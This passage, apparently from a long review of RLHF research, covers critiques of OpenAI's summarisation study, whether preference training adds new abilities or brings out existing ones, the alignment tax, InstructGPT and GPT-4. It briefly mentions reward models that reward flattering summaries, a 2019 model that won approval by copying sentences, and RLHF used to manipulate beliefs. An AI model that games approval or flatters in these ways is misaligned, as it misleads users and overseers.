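The blogger nostalgebraist made the best-known criticism of the 2020 study, first in a comment on *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), a LessWrong post linking to OpenAI's announcement, and then at greater length in *on learning to summarize*. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, the people who judged the final summaries had also supplied the preferences used to train the model. The imitation models, which learned from Reddit, came out about level with Reddit's own summaries, while the preference-trained models scored higher with the labellers they had learned from. On this view, any other outcome would have meant that something had gone badly wrong, so we can learn little from the win rate.

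Ziegler and colleagues had pointed out the same risk a year earlier, but the 2020 study had a partial defence that the 2019 study lacked. Its labellers agreed with the researchers as often as the researchers agreed with each other, so the model was learning the researchers' written standard and not just the labellers' private habits. Other readers might not share that standard. Somebody who reads Reddit for the jokes, for example, might prefer the posters' own summaries. Only judges who had taken no part in the training could settle whether other readers shared it.

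The criticism also applies to the claim that the models beat human writers. Under the same LessWrong post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the Reddit summaries vary in quality, so beating them doesn't make a model superhuman. Later work suggests that they were easy to beat. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) paid experienced annotators to summarise Reddit posts, also within 48 tokens. Evaluators preferred these summaries to the posters' own 72% of the time, while OpenAI's larger model had reached about 70% against the same kind of summary. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the model wrote summaries roughly as well as the paid annotators did.

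### Better data or reinforcement learning?

Preference training in the 2020 study drew on tens of thousands of judgements by well-supervised people, whereas the imitation models had only what Reddit users happened to write. A fair test would have been to spend the same money on paying people to write good summaries, then train a model to imitate those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say they left the comparison out because of its cost. The study therefore shows that preference training beats imitating mediocre examples, but whether it beats imitating good ones remains untested there.

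*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) tested training on written criticism. The researchers wrote comments on 100 machine-written summaries. A language model produced 20 revisions of each summary, software picked the revision closest in meaning to the comment, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate the chosen revisions. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the Reddit posters' own 51% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points. The figure was 44% when GPT-3 was trained on the unrevised summaries and 19% without this training. The study used neither reinforcement learning nor a reward model trained on comparisons. But GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 26 times as many as OpenAI's larger summariser, and its summaries still beat the posters' own less often than that model's did.

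The 2023 study came closer to running the missing test. Annotators commented on 5,000 summaries, wrote an ideal summary of each post, and compared pairs of summaries. Training GPT-3 on revisions based on the comments worked at least as well as training it on the ideal summaries, whether the team used 100, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. Adding a reward model trained on the comparisons gave better results than either kind of feedback alone. When the reward model picked the best of 64 summaries from the model trained on revisions, evaluators preferred its choice to the annotators' own summaries about 51% of the time.

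So feedback on a model's own output seems to be worth at least as much as good examples, and comparisons seem to add something that written comments don't. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Scheurer and colleagues matched the number of examples and not the cost of producing them. The revisions also came from a model that OpenAI had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so some earlier human feedback had gone into them. Length mattered here too. The longest revision beat a random one 65% of the time. The team's method throughout was to ask a language model which revision best followed the comment, and that choice beat a random one only 56% of the time.

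In *on learning to summarize*, nostalgebraist questions whether reinforcement learning was needed to make use of the comparisons. He argues that OpenAI had combined two nearly unrelated ideas, learning a reward model from human preferences and using reinforcement learning to maximise a score for a whole text, which could be any score. In this view, the good results might be due to the reward model, while reinforcement learning caused most of the trouble. Gwern, another writer, had tried OpenAI's earlier code on short pieces of music and found the reinforcement learning frustrating and unstable, though he later suspected that his reward model had been too small to pick up what he liked.

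Nostalgebraist proposed letting people mark the exact words that were wrong. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", a labeller could select "Canada", and training could make that word less likely in that place. This would be much more direct than rejecting the whole text, which doesn't identify the error. The method suits invented facts well but omissions less well, because a summary can leave out the main point without containing a wrong word, and the 2020 models had improved most in coverage.

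A later experiment on the same Reddit task separated some of these factors. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) compared two ways of using one set of preferences. Both started from the same imitation-trained model and used the same algorithm, DPO, with the same settings. The offline version trained on the stored pairs, while the online version trained on new summaries that the model wrote during training, ranked by a reward model. The online version did clearly better when GPT-4o judged the summaries, and it also did better on a measure that didn't involve GPT-4o. Adding a round of online training improved the offline model too, without any new human data.

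Better data can't explain that difference, since both versions drew on the same human judgements. Training a model on its own fresh output evidently helps. The online version used DPO, so the benefit doesn't depend on PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used, which others have found hard to get working. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty of reproducing OpenAI's results to the many small implementation choices that affect training stability.

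These results don't show how much of the improvement from 2019 to 2020 came from better labels, because the 2020 models were also larger and started reinforcement learning from an imitation-trained model, whereas the main 2019 models started from the base model. Starting from an imitation-trained model probably reduced the copying by itself. When Ziegler and colleagues did this, the resulting model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit, though just 11 of its 30 checked summaries were accurate. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post guessed that label quality and model size mattered most, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

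### Agreement among labellers is not enough

Gooding and Mansoor tested whether a reward model learns best from comparisons on which people agree. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 comparisons from the 2020 data: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced mixture, and a random sample. The model trained on the mixture predicted people's choices on new pairs best, and the one trained on the low-agreement set did worst. Pairs that everyone agrees on tend to differ in obvious ways, so a reward model trained only on those may not learn to recognise subtler differences.

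The choice of comparisons also changed which kind of quality the reward model tracked. Gooding and Mansoor compared the scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. These are the figures for each reward model at its most accurate:

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
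|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Balanced mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The mixture was best at predicting what people would choose, but it tracked factual consistency much less closely than the high-agreement set did. It even did worse on consistency than two versions of ROUGE, which scored 0.53 and 0.59. A developer who picked a reward model by its accuracy on human choices would have picked the mixture, and might have got summaries that were more coherent and relevant but less often true.

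Gooding and Mansoor also used the four reward models to train a small summariser, and the mixture again did best. But they measured this only with ROUGE, which had matched labellers' choices no better than chance on OpenAI's better summaries. The result is therefore weak evidence that people would have preferred the mixture's summaries.

### Measuring faithfulness separately

A win rate combines accuracy with everything else that labellers like, so it can't show how often summaries contain false statements. *Faithful by Design* (2026) measured faithfulness directly. It had three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each summarise 200 clinical trials for three audiences, which produced 1,800 summaries. A small language model then estimated the probability that each sentence followed from the trial's record. A summary's faithfulness score is the share of its sentences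 with a probability above 50%.

Such a score doesn't depend on what readers enjoy, but it doesn't detect every flaw in a summary. The 2019 model that copied sentences would get nearly full marks, because a copied sentence nearly always follows from its source. A summary that reported a drug's benefits but left out its side effects could score 100%.

Automated judging can also bring back the problem that nostalgebraist raised. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a length limit reduces invented details in summaries of Arabic texts. Seven language models judge the summaries, and six of them are also among the models being tested. A model that tends to invent a certain kind of detail may also tend to overlook it when judging.

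### A closer fit or a better summariser?

OpenAI presented the 2020 study as safety work. Stiennon and colleagues write that they mainly wanted to align machine learning systems with their designers' preferences, since many systems optimise simple measures that only roughly match what the designers intend. The results fit this description well. The researchers taught labellers a standard for summaries that imitation didn't capture, and the trained models met it more often than much larger models did.

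The same results also amount to a better product, since a company that wanted good summaries could now get them from a model a tenth of the size. OpenAI itself noted that human feedback is a cheaper way to make a model good at a particular task than making the model bigger. Stiennon and colleagues add that the technique works for any task where people can judge the output, including harmful tasks such as manipulating what people believe.

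The 2019 result shows why approval alone can't decide between these readings. The model's win rate against human summaries reached 96%, higher than any in the 2020 study, even though it wasn't doing what its designers wanted and did no better than an article's first three sentences. The case for either kind of progress in 2020 therefore rests on the labellers' agreement with the researchers, the higher ratings for accuracy and coverage, and the results on news.

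Under the test from the Codex paper, the improvement counts as alignment if the imitation-trained model could already write the better summaries and detect when users wanted them. The 2020 study didn't test this. However, its reward models started as copies of the same imitation-trained network, and after training on the comparisons they could nearly always detect when a summary had reversed people's roles. This is a hint that the network already represented much of the information needed to identify who did what. But the reward models could also have learned some of this from the comparisons, in which case part of the improvement was new ability.

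## Does preference training add new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Experiments on open models suggest that preference training mostly doesn't add new abilities, at least to models that have already been through supervised fine-tuning. There is also a mathematical argument that it can't have given OpenAI's summarisers any new ability, because it only makes some of a model's existing outputs more likely and others less, but this argument is weaker than it looks.

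### The ideal result of training under a KL penalty

In RLHF, the reward for an output is the reward model's score r minus β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the output's probability. Suppose we could set the probability of every output directly, instead of through a network's weights. Which probabilities would give the highest average reward?

Moving a little probability onto an output gains its score but also raises its penalty. The net gain per unit of probability moved is

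r − β log(new probability / old probability)

less a constant that is the same for every output. If this quantity were higher for one output than for the others, moving more probability onto that output would raise the average. Under the best policy, it must therefore be equal for all outputs. Setting it equal to a constant and rearranging gives

new probability = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Here exp(r/β) is e raised to the power r/β, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the exact solution that DPO relies on.

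Suppose β is 1, 5% of a model's summaries of an article are faithful, and every faithful summary scores 3 points more than every unfaithful one. Since exp(3) is about 20, training multiplies the weight of the faithful summaries by 20 relative to the rest. Their weight rises from 0.05 to 1.00 while the weight of the others stays at 0.95, so about 51% of the summaries are now faithful. If the reward model gave the extra 3 points to flattering summaries instead, training would multiply their weight by the same factor.

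If an output starts with a probability of one in a million and also scores 3 points more than everything else, its probability rises to about two in 100,000. Someone who asked the trained model a thousand times would have only a 2% chance of seeing it. An output that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

Lv, Sun and colleagues conclude in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) that RLHF can amplify a model's reasoning abilities but can't create new ones. They count a model as able to answer a question if it gives the correct answer any probability above zero. The ideal policy under RLHF only reweights the starting model's probabilities, so it can't produce an answer to which the starting model gave zero probability.

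### Why reweighting is a weak limit

Unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens when sampling, a language model gives every possible text some probability, because its last step turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which is never zero. An untrained network that chose evenly among 50,000 tokens would have less than a one in 10^225 chance of writing any given 48-token summary. Yet under Lv and colleagues' definition, this network already has the capacity to summarise. A useful definition needs a threshold, such as producing the right answer within a practical number of attempts, and reweighting outputs can move a model across it.

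How far preference training can shift the model depends on β. At β = 0.1, a 3-point advantage multiplies an output's odds by about ten trillion, which makes a one-in-a-million output almost certain. The practical obstacle is finding that output, because the policy would need about a million attempts to produce it before reinforcement learning could reward it.

Training also samples repeatedly from the latest version of the policy, so an output that has become slightly more likely appears more often and earns more reward. Within a single run, the penalty is still measured against the starting model, and the formula still gives the ideal endpoint. But developers can begin another run from the trained model, which then becomes the new reference for the penalty. With β = 1 and a 3-point advantage, the one-in-a-million output would reach 14% after four ideal runs and 77% after five. Each run only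 reweights existing outputs, but users of the final model would regularly get an answer that almost nobody could have got from the original model.

The formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all of them. A model that gets each step right a quarter of the time solves a ten-step problem about once in a million attempts, too rarely to learn from. But it solves two-step problems once in 16 attempts, often enough to learn from. If practice on these raises its success on each step to 93%, the model will solve the ten-step problem nearly half the time, even though it was never rewarded for solving one.

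In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show how far preference training can take a model beyond its examples in practice. The small Llama model they started with averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. They used DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. Afterwards, it averaged 81 headings per answer and turned nearly every word into one. When they instead trained the model to imitate the three-heading answers, the average fell to 4.4. DPO had taught the model to prefer more headings, so it went far past the three in its preferred examples.

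The result shows that preference training can make a model regularly do something it almost never did before, even though an answer with 81 headings is useless. The ideal formula also doesn't describe every current pipeline. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty in the final reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 and report that this caused no over-optimisation.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

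The best-known claim that later training mostly brings out existing abilities came from an experiment with supervised fine-tuning. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Alignment, meaning the training that turns a base model into an assistant, would then teach it only which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people, and a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained a base model on 1,000 varied prompts with answers in a consistent style, and it became a strong assistant.

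Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that this experiment and its successors mainly tested conversation, where a change of style can improve results a lot. For tasks such as mathematics, they found that scores kept rising as they added fine-tuning examples. The scores roughly followed a power law, a curve on which each doubling of the examples changes the score by the same proportion. If the examples only taught a format, the scores should have leveled off early.

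*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how much of alignment is superficial, meaning that a base model could gain it from changes to its last layer alone. Such changes accounted for much of the benefit of alignment, especially on tests of safety and toxicity, but reasoning tasks needed deeper changes. So declining to write an insult may require little more than a different choice among outputs already available to the model, while solving a maths problem more reliably requires changes to the computation before that choice.

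These studies disagree partly because they use "superficial" to mean different things: needing few examples, plateauing early, or changing a single layer. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never defined precisely enough to test the original hypothesis. They report that Nathan Lambert, one of the Olmo 3 researchers, raised an objection in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similar to Raghavendra's. They think both critics assume that a model with an ability should reach its best score almost immediately.

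### Measuring how much a model still needs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose to measure task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. The program can use a language model, and its length includes everything added to the model, such as instructions, examples or changes to its weights, but not the model itself. If a short program reaches a high score using a model, the model must already contain most of what the task requires.

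Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, so the team built many programs and recorded the shortest one they found for each score. Some programs put a compressed prompt before each question, while others fine-tuned the model on compressed training examples or stored weight changes. The team measured every program in bits, so it could compare prompting with fine-tuning directly. The recorded lengths are upper limits, because shorter programs may exist.

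One of the tasks was GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The three base models solved between 3% and 30% of them without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or roughly a paragraph of plain text) raised the largest model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to 72%. Reaching 78% took a 151-kilobyte program, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

So both sides can be partly right. A base model can contain most of what it needs to score well, as the hypothesis implies, but the best possible score requires much more information, as the critics found.

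The team then compared models before and after post-training, which covers everything done after pretraining:

| Model and task | Best score, pretrained | Program needed for that score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, maths (GSM8K) | 67.6% | about 0.6 megabytes |
| Olmo 3 7B, instructions (IFEval) | 68.5% | about 3 megabytes |
| SmolLM3 3B, maths (GSM8K) | 58.4% | about 6.2 gigabytes |

The team could get an untrained copy of Olmo 3 7B to score at most 1.1% on GSM8K, so pretraining made good performance possible. But before post-training, getting that performance out of the model could take a large program. After post-training, a program of less than a kilobyte could be enough for strong scores, and lengthening programs beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) had little effect.

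SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, so a 6.2-gigabyte program is about as large as the model itself and amounts to replacing all the weights. It makes little sense to describe a score reached this way as already present in the original model, though a much shorter program might have reached the same score.

Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than make the old best score easier to reach. However, the post-training of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so some of the improvement may come from practice on the same kinds of question.

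These results don't isolate the effect of preference training, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared only the final pretrained and final post-trained models. SmolLM3's post-training included supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and Olmo 3's also included reinforcement learning. The drop from gigabytes to less than a kilobyte could have happened at any of these stages.

### What the preference stage contributes by itself

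Ettinger and colleagues published scores for Olmo 3 after each stage. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version that answers without visible reasoning, averaged over three runs:

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition-style problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
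| BigBenchHard (varied reasoning tasks) | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |

DPO nearly tripled the model's AIME score by bringing back some of what the model it was built from could already do. The team had started from the reasoning version of Olmo 3 after that version's own supervised fine-tuning, when it scored 57.6 by working through problems at length. Further supervised fine-tuning taught the new model to answer briefly, and its score was 7.2 before DPO.

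Length probably explains part of the recovery. Preference data tends to favour longer answers, and longer answers give a model more room to work through a maths problem. When the team limited the difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, the model wrote less and its maths scores fell. The team kept the limit anyway because they found the shorter answers more usable.

The preference stage added only two points on MMLU, which depends heavily on knowledge of facts, but 14 on MATH and 18 on BigBenchHard. One would expect this pattern if the stage mainly changed how the model used its knowledge, but the evidence is only suggestive because the preference data wasn't designed to teach facts.

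Human comparisons might carry different information from these machine-made pairs, such as what readers find clear, so the results may not show what models learned from the labellers in OpenAI's early experiments.

### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Geng and colleagues studied the preference stage more closely, using Tülu 3, an earlier open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The Tülu 3 team had collected answers from a range of strong models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues replaced these with answers from two small Qwen models, always treating the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. They then ran DPO on the supervised fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, while training on the original preference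 data raised it to 63.0.

The Qwen model that wrote the preferred answers averaged 57.5, about the same as Tülu before DPO, so after DPO Tülu averaged well above the model it was learning from. But on MATH, Qwen scored 63.1 and Tülu only 31.2 before DPO. Tülu improved to 42.6 with DPO, so it may have learned some mathematics from Qwen.

A cleaner case came from pairs written by two even smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters. They solved 66% and 39% of GSM8K problems, while Tülu already solved 76%. After DPO on their answers, Tülu solved 80%, a score it couldn't have reached by copying either of them.

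One explanation is that Tülu could already solve the extra problems and that training on the contrast made it use its better habits more consistently. The team's comparison of 21 datasets supports this. In each dataset, a larger Qwen model wrote the preferred answers and a smaller one wrote the rejected answers. Tülu gained more as the gap in quality widened to about half a point on a five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off. Once the preferred answers were about as good as Tülu's own, making them better helped very little. If Tülu had been learning how to solve problems from the preferred answers, those from a 72-billion-parameter model should have helped it much more than those from a 3-billion-parameter one. By contrast, when the team trained Tülu to copy the preferred answers, it improved only if they came from a stronger model, and it improved more as that model got stronger.

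Ettinger and colleagues saw something similar. When they first updated their preference data, using a better judge and better models to write the answers, the average score stayed about the same. It rose after they deliberately made the rejected answers worse.

However, a model could surpass both of its teachers for another reason. Geng and colleagues prove that this can happen in logistic regression, a simple method of sorting inputs into two classes. The truth and each classifier can be pictured as arrows. A poor teacher's arrow points partly towards the truth and partly in a wrong direction. Training a student to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse teacher's moves it along the difference between their arrows. Because the better teacher's arrow points more nearly towards the truth, the difference also points partly towards the truth, however poor both teachers are. With enough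 dimensions, the wrong part of the difference rarely lines up with the student's existing errors, so a suitable amount of training makes the student more accurate.

The student in this proof has no hidden skill to bring out. It becomes more accurate because the contrast between the teachers contains information about the truth that the student lacked. Language models are far more complicated than this student, and the proof doesn't show that Tülu learned this way. But it means that outperforming both teachers isn't enough to show that a model already had the ability.

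### Giving the model more attempts

Researchers can also look for existing abilities by letting a model try each problem many times. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for very large k hardly changes.

Ettinger and colleagues applied this test to the reasoning version of Olmo 3. On AIME problems, the DPO model did better than the supervised one at every k up to 32. They conclude that DPO expanded what the model could solve, rather than only making its successes more frequent.

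But 32 attempts are too few to establish this. If a model solves a certain problem on 1% of attempts, it has a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 32. If training raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 81%, even though the model could already solve the problem. With 1,000 attempts, both models would almost certainly succeed, and the apparent expansion would disappear. A convincing test would need far more attempts, and problems that the original model still failed to solve.

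Researchers have the same dispute about reinforcement learning with automatic checks. According to Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that this training improves pass@1, but that base models can do better than trained ones on pass@k when k is large. Lv and colleagues take this as support for the reweighting argument. With many attempts, though, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would solve about 63% of the problems. Wen and colleagues (2026) checked the intermediate steps as well and reported that training had expanded the models' reasoning abilities. Ettinger and colleagues also found a higher pass@32 after applying this training directly to the Olmo 3 base model but, as with DPO, 32 attempts are not decisive.

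### How little has to change inside the model

If preference training mostly selects among existing behaviours, small changes to a model should be enough. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured how much each training stage changed the weights of several open models, relative to the weights' overall size. The DPO stages changed them by 0.01% to 0.1%, supervised fine-tuning by about 15%, and long stretches of pretraining by more than a third.

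Shiromani also compared each weight change with random changes of the same size. Supervised fine-tuning altered the models' next-token probabilities about five times as much as a random change, while DPO altered them roughly 400 to 23,000 times as much. So DPO moves the weights very little, but in directions to which the outputs are extremely sensitive.

Part of this contrast arises because DPO stops so soon. In most of Shiromani's controlled runs, the effect per unit of weight movement fell during training, and when both methods had moved a small model's weights equally far, DPO's effect was only two to four times as large as the other method's. The measure also tracks changes in output probabilities, which may not correspond to changes in ability. DPO's small movement fits the idea that it brings out existing behaviour, but a small change to the weights could still make a new computation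 work.

Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that preference training brings out existing abilities. They left a model's weights unchanged and trained a small add-on that adjusted the model's internal signals at a few points while it wrote. The add-ons had between 256 and 16,384 parameters, whereas one of the models, GPT-J, has 6 billion. The add-ons performed about as well as DPO on three kinds of task, including summarising the Reddit posts that OpenAI had used. An add-on of that size can't hold much knowledge about how to summarise, so the models must have had most of it already.

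The same study suggests why a model might not use an ability it has. Many components contribute to each next-token prediction, and some make the desired behaviour more likely while others make it less likely. In some cases, changing the output of one component switched the model from one behaviour to the other. DPO often weakened the opposing components but didn't always remove their influence.

These models had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that a base model could summarise equally well with such a small adjustment. Zhang and colleagues also compared their add-ons with existing DPO models without matching the training data or computation. Still, this is the most direct evidence that the ability existed before preference training.

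### Is an ability new if nobody could reach it before?

If a model gives an answer only once in a million attempts, it effectively can't give that answer to someone who reads one reply. If repeated training makes the answer appear half the time, the model has gained a new ability from that person's point of view.

Whether people can use a model's ability depends on how they can check its answers as well as on the model. When tests can identify a correct computer program, an engineer can generate a million attempts and keep one that passes. This doesn't work for a legal argument that only an expert can assess, because nobody could review a million attempts to find the good one. The reward model in RLHF is one way to check answers. Developers use it to select good answers once, during training, so that users don't have to.

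Task complexity lets us treat this question as a matter of degree. It's reasonable to say that a model already had an ability if a sentence of instructions is enough to get a good score, and more reasonable to say that the ability was added if a good score takes gigabytes of new weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to draw a line between these cases because they see no principled place for one.

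Where to draw the line between new and existing abilities also depends on why we are asking. Under the Codex test, an ability that brief fine-tuning can bring out counts as existing even if no user had ever seen it. But someone who wants to know how AI has changed what people can do has to ask who could use the ability before, and how much money or effort that took.

Bringing out an ability is much easier with access to the model's weights. Anyone can fine-tune an openly released model, so a dangerous ability that takes only a kilobyte of information to bring out is already available to people with modest technical skill. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using task complexity to measure this risk. When a company keeps the weights private, outsiders can use only the abilities they can draw out through its interface, and the company's preference training helps determine which abilities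 those are.

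## What does preference training do to performance on other tasks?

Preference training changes weights that the model uses for every task, so it can affect performance on tasks the labellers never saw. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance lost, or the extra resources spent, in aligning a model. The tax is negative when the training improves performance.

Whether preference training raises or lowers performance on other tasks bears on whether alignment and capability are separate. If a model fits people's wishes better after training but scores lower on tests of general ability, greater ability can't explain the better fit. If both improve, the same change may have caused both, and it may be hard to get one without the other. Researchers have measured both losses (an "alignment tax") and gains, depending on the model's size, the training data, the algorithm and the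 choice of tests.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues wanted GPT-3 to follow all kinds of instructions. They trained versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, mainly on prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. Customers asked the model to write something in nearly half of these prompts and asked for a summary in about 4%. The test prompts came from different customers.

Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples of instructions and answers, so a good prompt could produce part of the improvement without fine-tuning.

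The team also hired a second group of labellers who supplied no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. This partly answers nostalgebraist's objection to the 2020 summarisation study, in which the judges had apparently also supplied the preferences. However, both groups of InstructGPT labellers came from the same contracting firms.

On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's. The smallest InstructGPT model, however, did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

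InstructGPT's toxicity depended heavily on its instructions. When a prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

At first, the training also made the model worse at several public tests. It lost ground in reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), in choosing a sensible ending for a passage (HellaSwag) and in translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximise became

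average of R + γ × average log probability of pretraining text

R is the usual reward minus the KL penalty, and γ sets the weight of the second term, which rewards the model for predicting ordinary text well. Adding this term reduced the drops in performance on every test and lifted the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Labellers liked its answers about as much as before.

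A stronger KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the model's answers to training prompts, so it does little to protect skills those prompts don't require.

Customers may have hardly noticed the remaining losses. Public tests favour classification and question answering because they are easy to mark, but these tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public test tasks rewritten as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

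Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a quadrillion operations per second.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

### Small models lost and large models gained

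The following month, Anthropic reported a negative tax for larger models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers applied full RLHF to models with up to 52 billion parameters and tested them on general knowledge, common sense and reading. Small models got worse after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better when answering without examples and stayed about the same when the prompt included a few worked examples. An earlier Anthropic study, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), had found that modest alignment methods did not compromise the performance of large models.

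The gain probably came from elicitation, since a few examples in the prompt removed it. Bai and colleagues found something similar in programming. They applied RLHF to models already trained on Python code, with almost no code in the feedback. RLHF again hurt the small models' performance and improved the large ones', but the largest code model did slightly better without RLHF when its prompt included a couple of code examples.

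Bai and colleagues also put buggy code in the prompt, as the Codex team had done to test for what it considered misalignment. RLHF had improved ordinary programming scores, but on these prompts the RLHF models did no better than the code models they had started from.

The difference between small and large models may be partly an artefact. The feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training answers resembled what a large model would write anyway. Listing the options explicitly in the multiple-choice questions also tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

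### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

A year later, OpenAI found almost no tax on a much stronger model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams:

| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
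| SAT maths | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| SAT writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| Average of all exams | 73.7% | 74.0% |

OpenAI concluded that this training did not substantially alter the base model's capability. Scores on some exams changed by ten percentage points or more, but many of them are short. On a 40-question GRE section, for example, a ten-point gain is four more right answers. OpenAI left out written answers because the base model has trouble following instructions, which would have made the comparison unfair.

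RLHF can also affect calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *SuperHF* (2023), which introduced a supervised alternative to RLHF, cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report as evidence that RLHF can significantly hurt calibration. In its own experiments on smaller models, RLHF slightly improved the calibration of a LLaMA base model but worsened that of a model already trained to follow instructions.

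Poor calibration doesn't necessarily lower an exam score, but it makes it harder for users to know which answers to check. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat accuracy as a capability and calibration as a safety goal. By that standard, a model whose calibration gets worse while its accuracy stays the same has lost some safety and gained no capability.

### Better answers with less variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested whether the benefits of RLHF carry over to unfamiliar inputs. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models to summarise Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. They also tested existing instruction-following models on increasingly unfamiliar instructions. GPT-4 judged each output against a reference answer.

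The RLHF models beat those with only supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. But when the summarisation models were tested on news instead of Reddit posts, performance fell by about the same amount for both kinds, so the RLHF models did better on news mainly because they were already better on Reddit. Their performance fell clearly less than that of the supervised models only on the hardest instructions, which contained several steps that built on each other.

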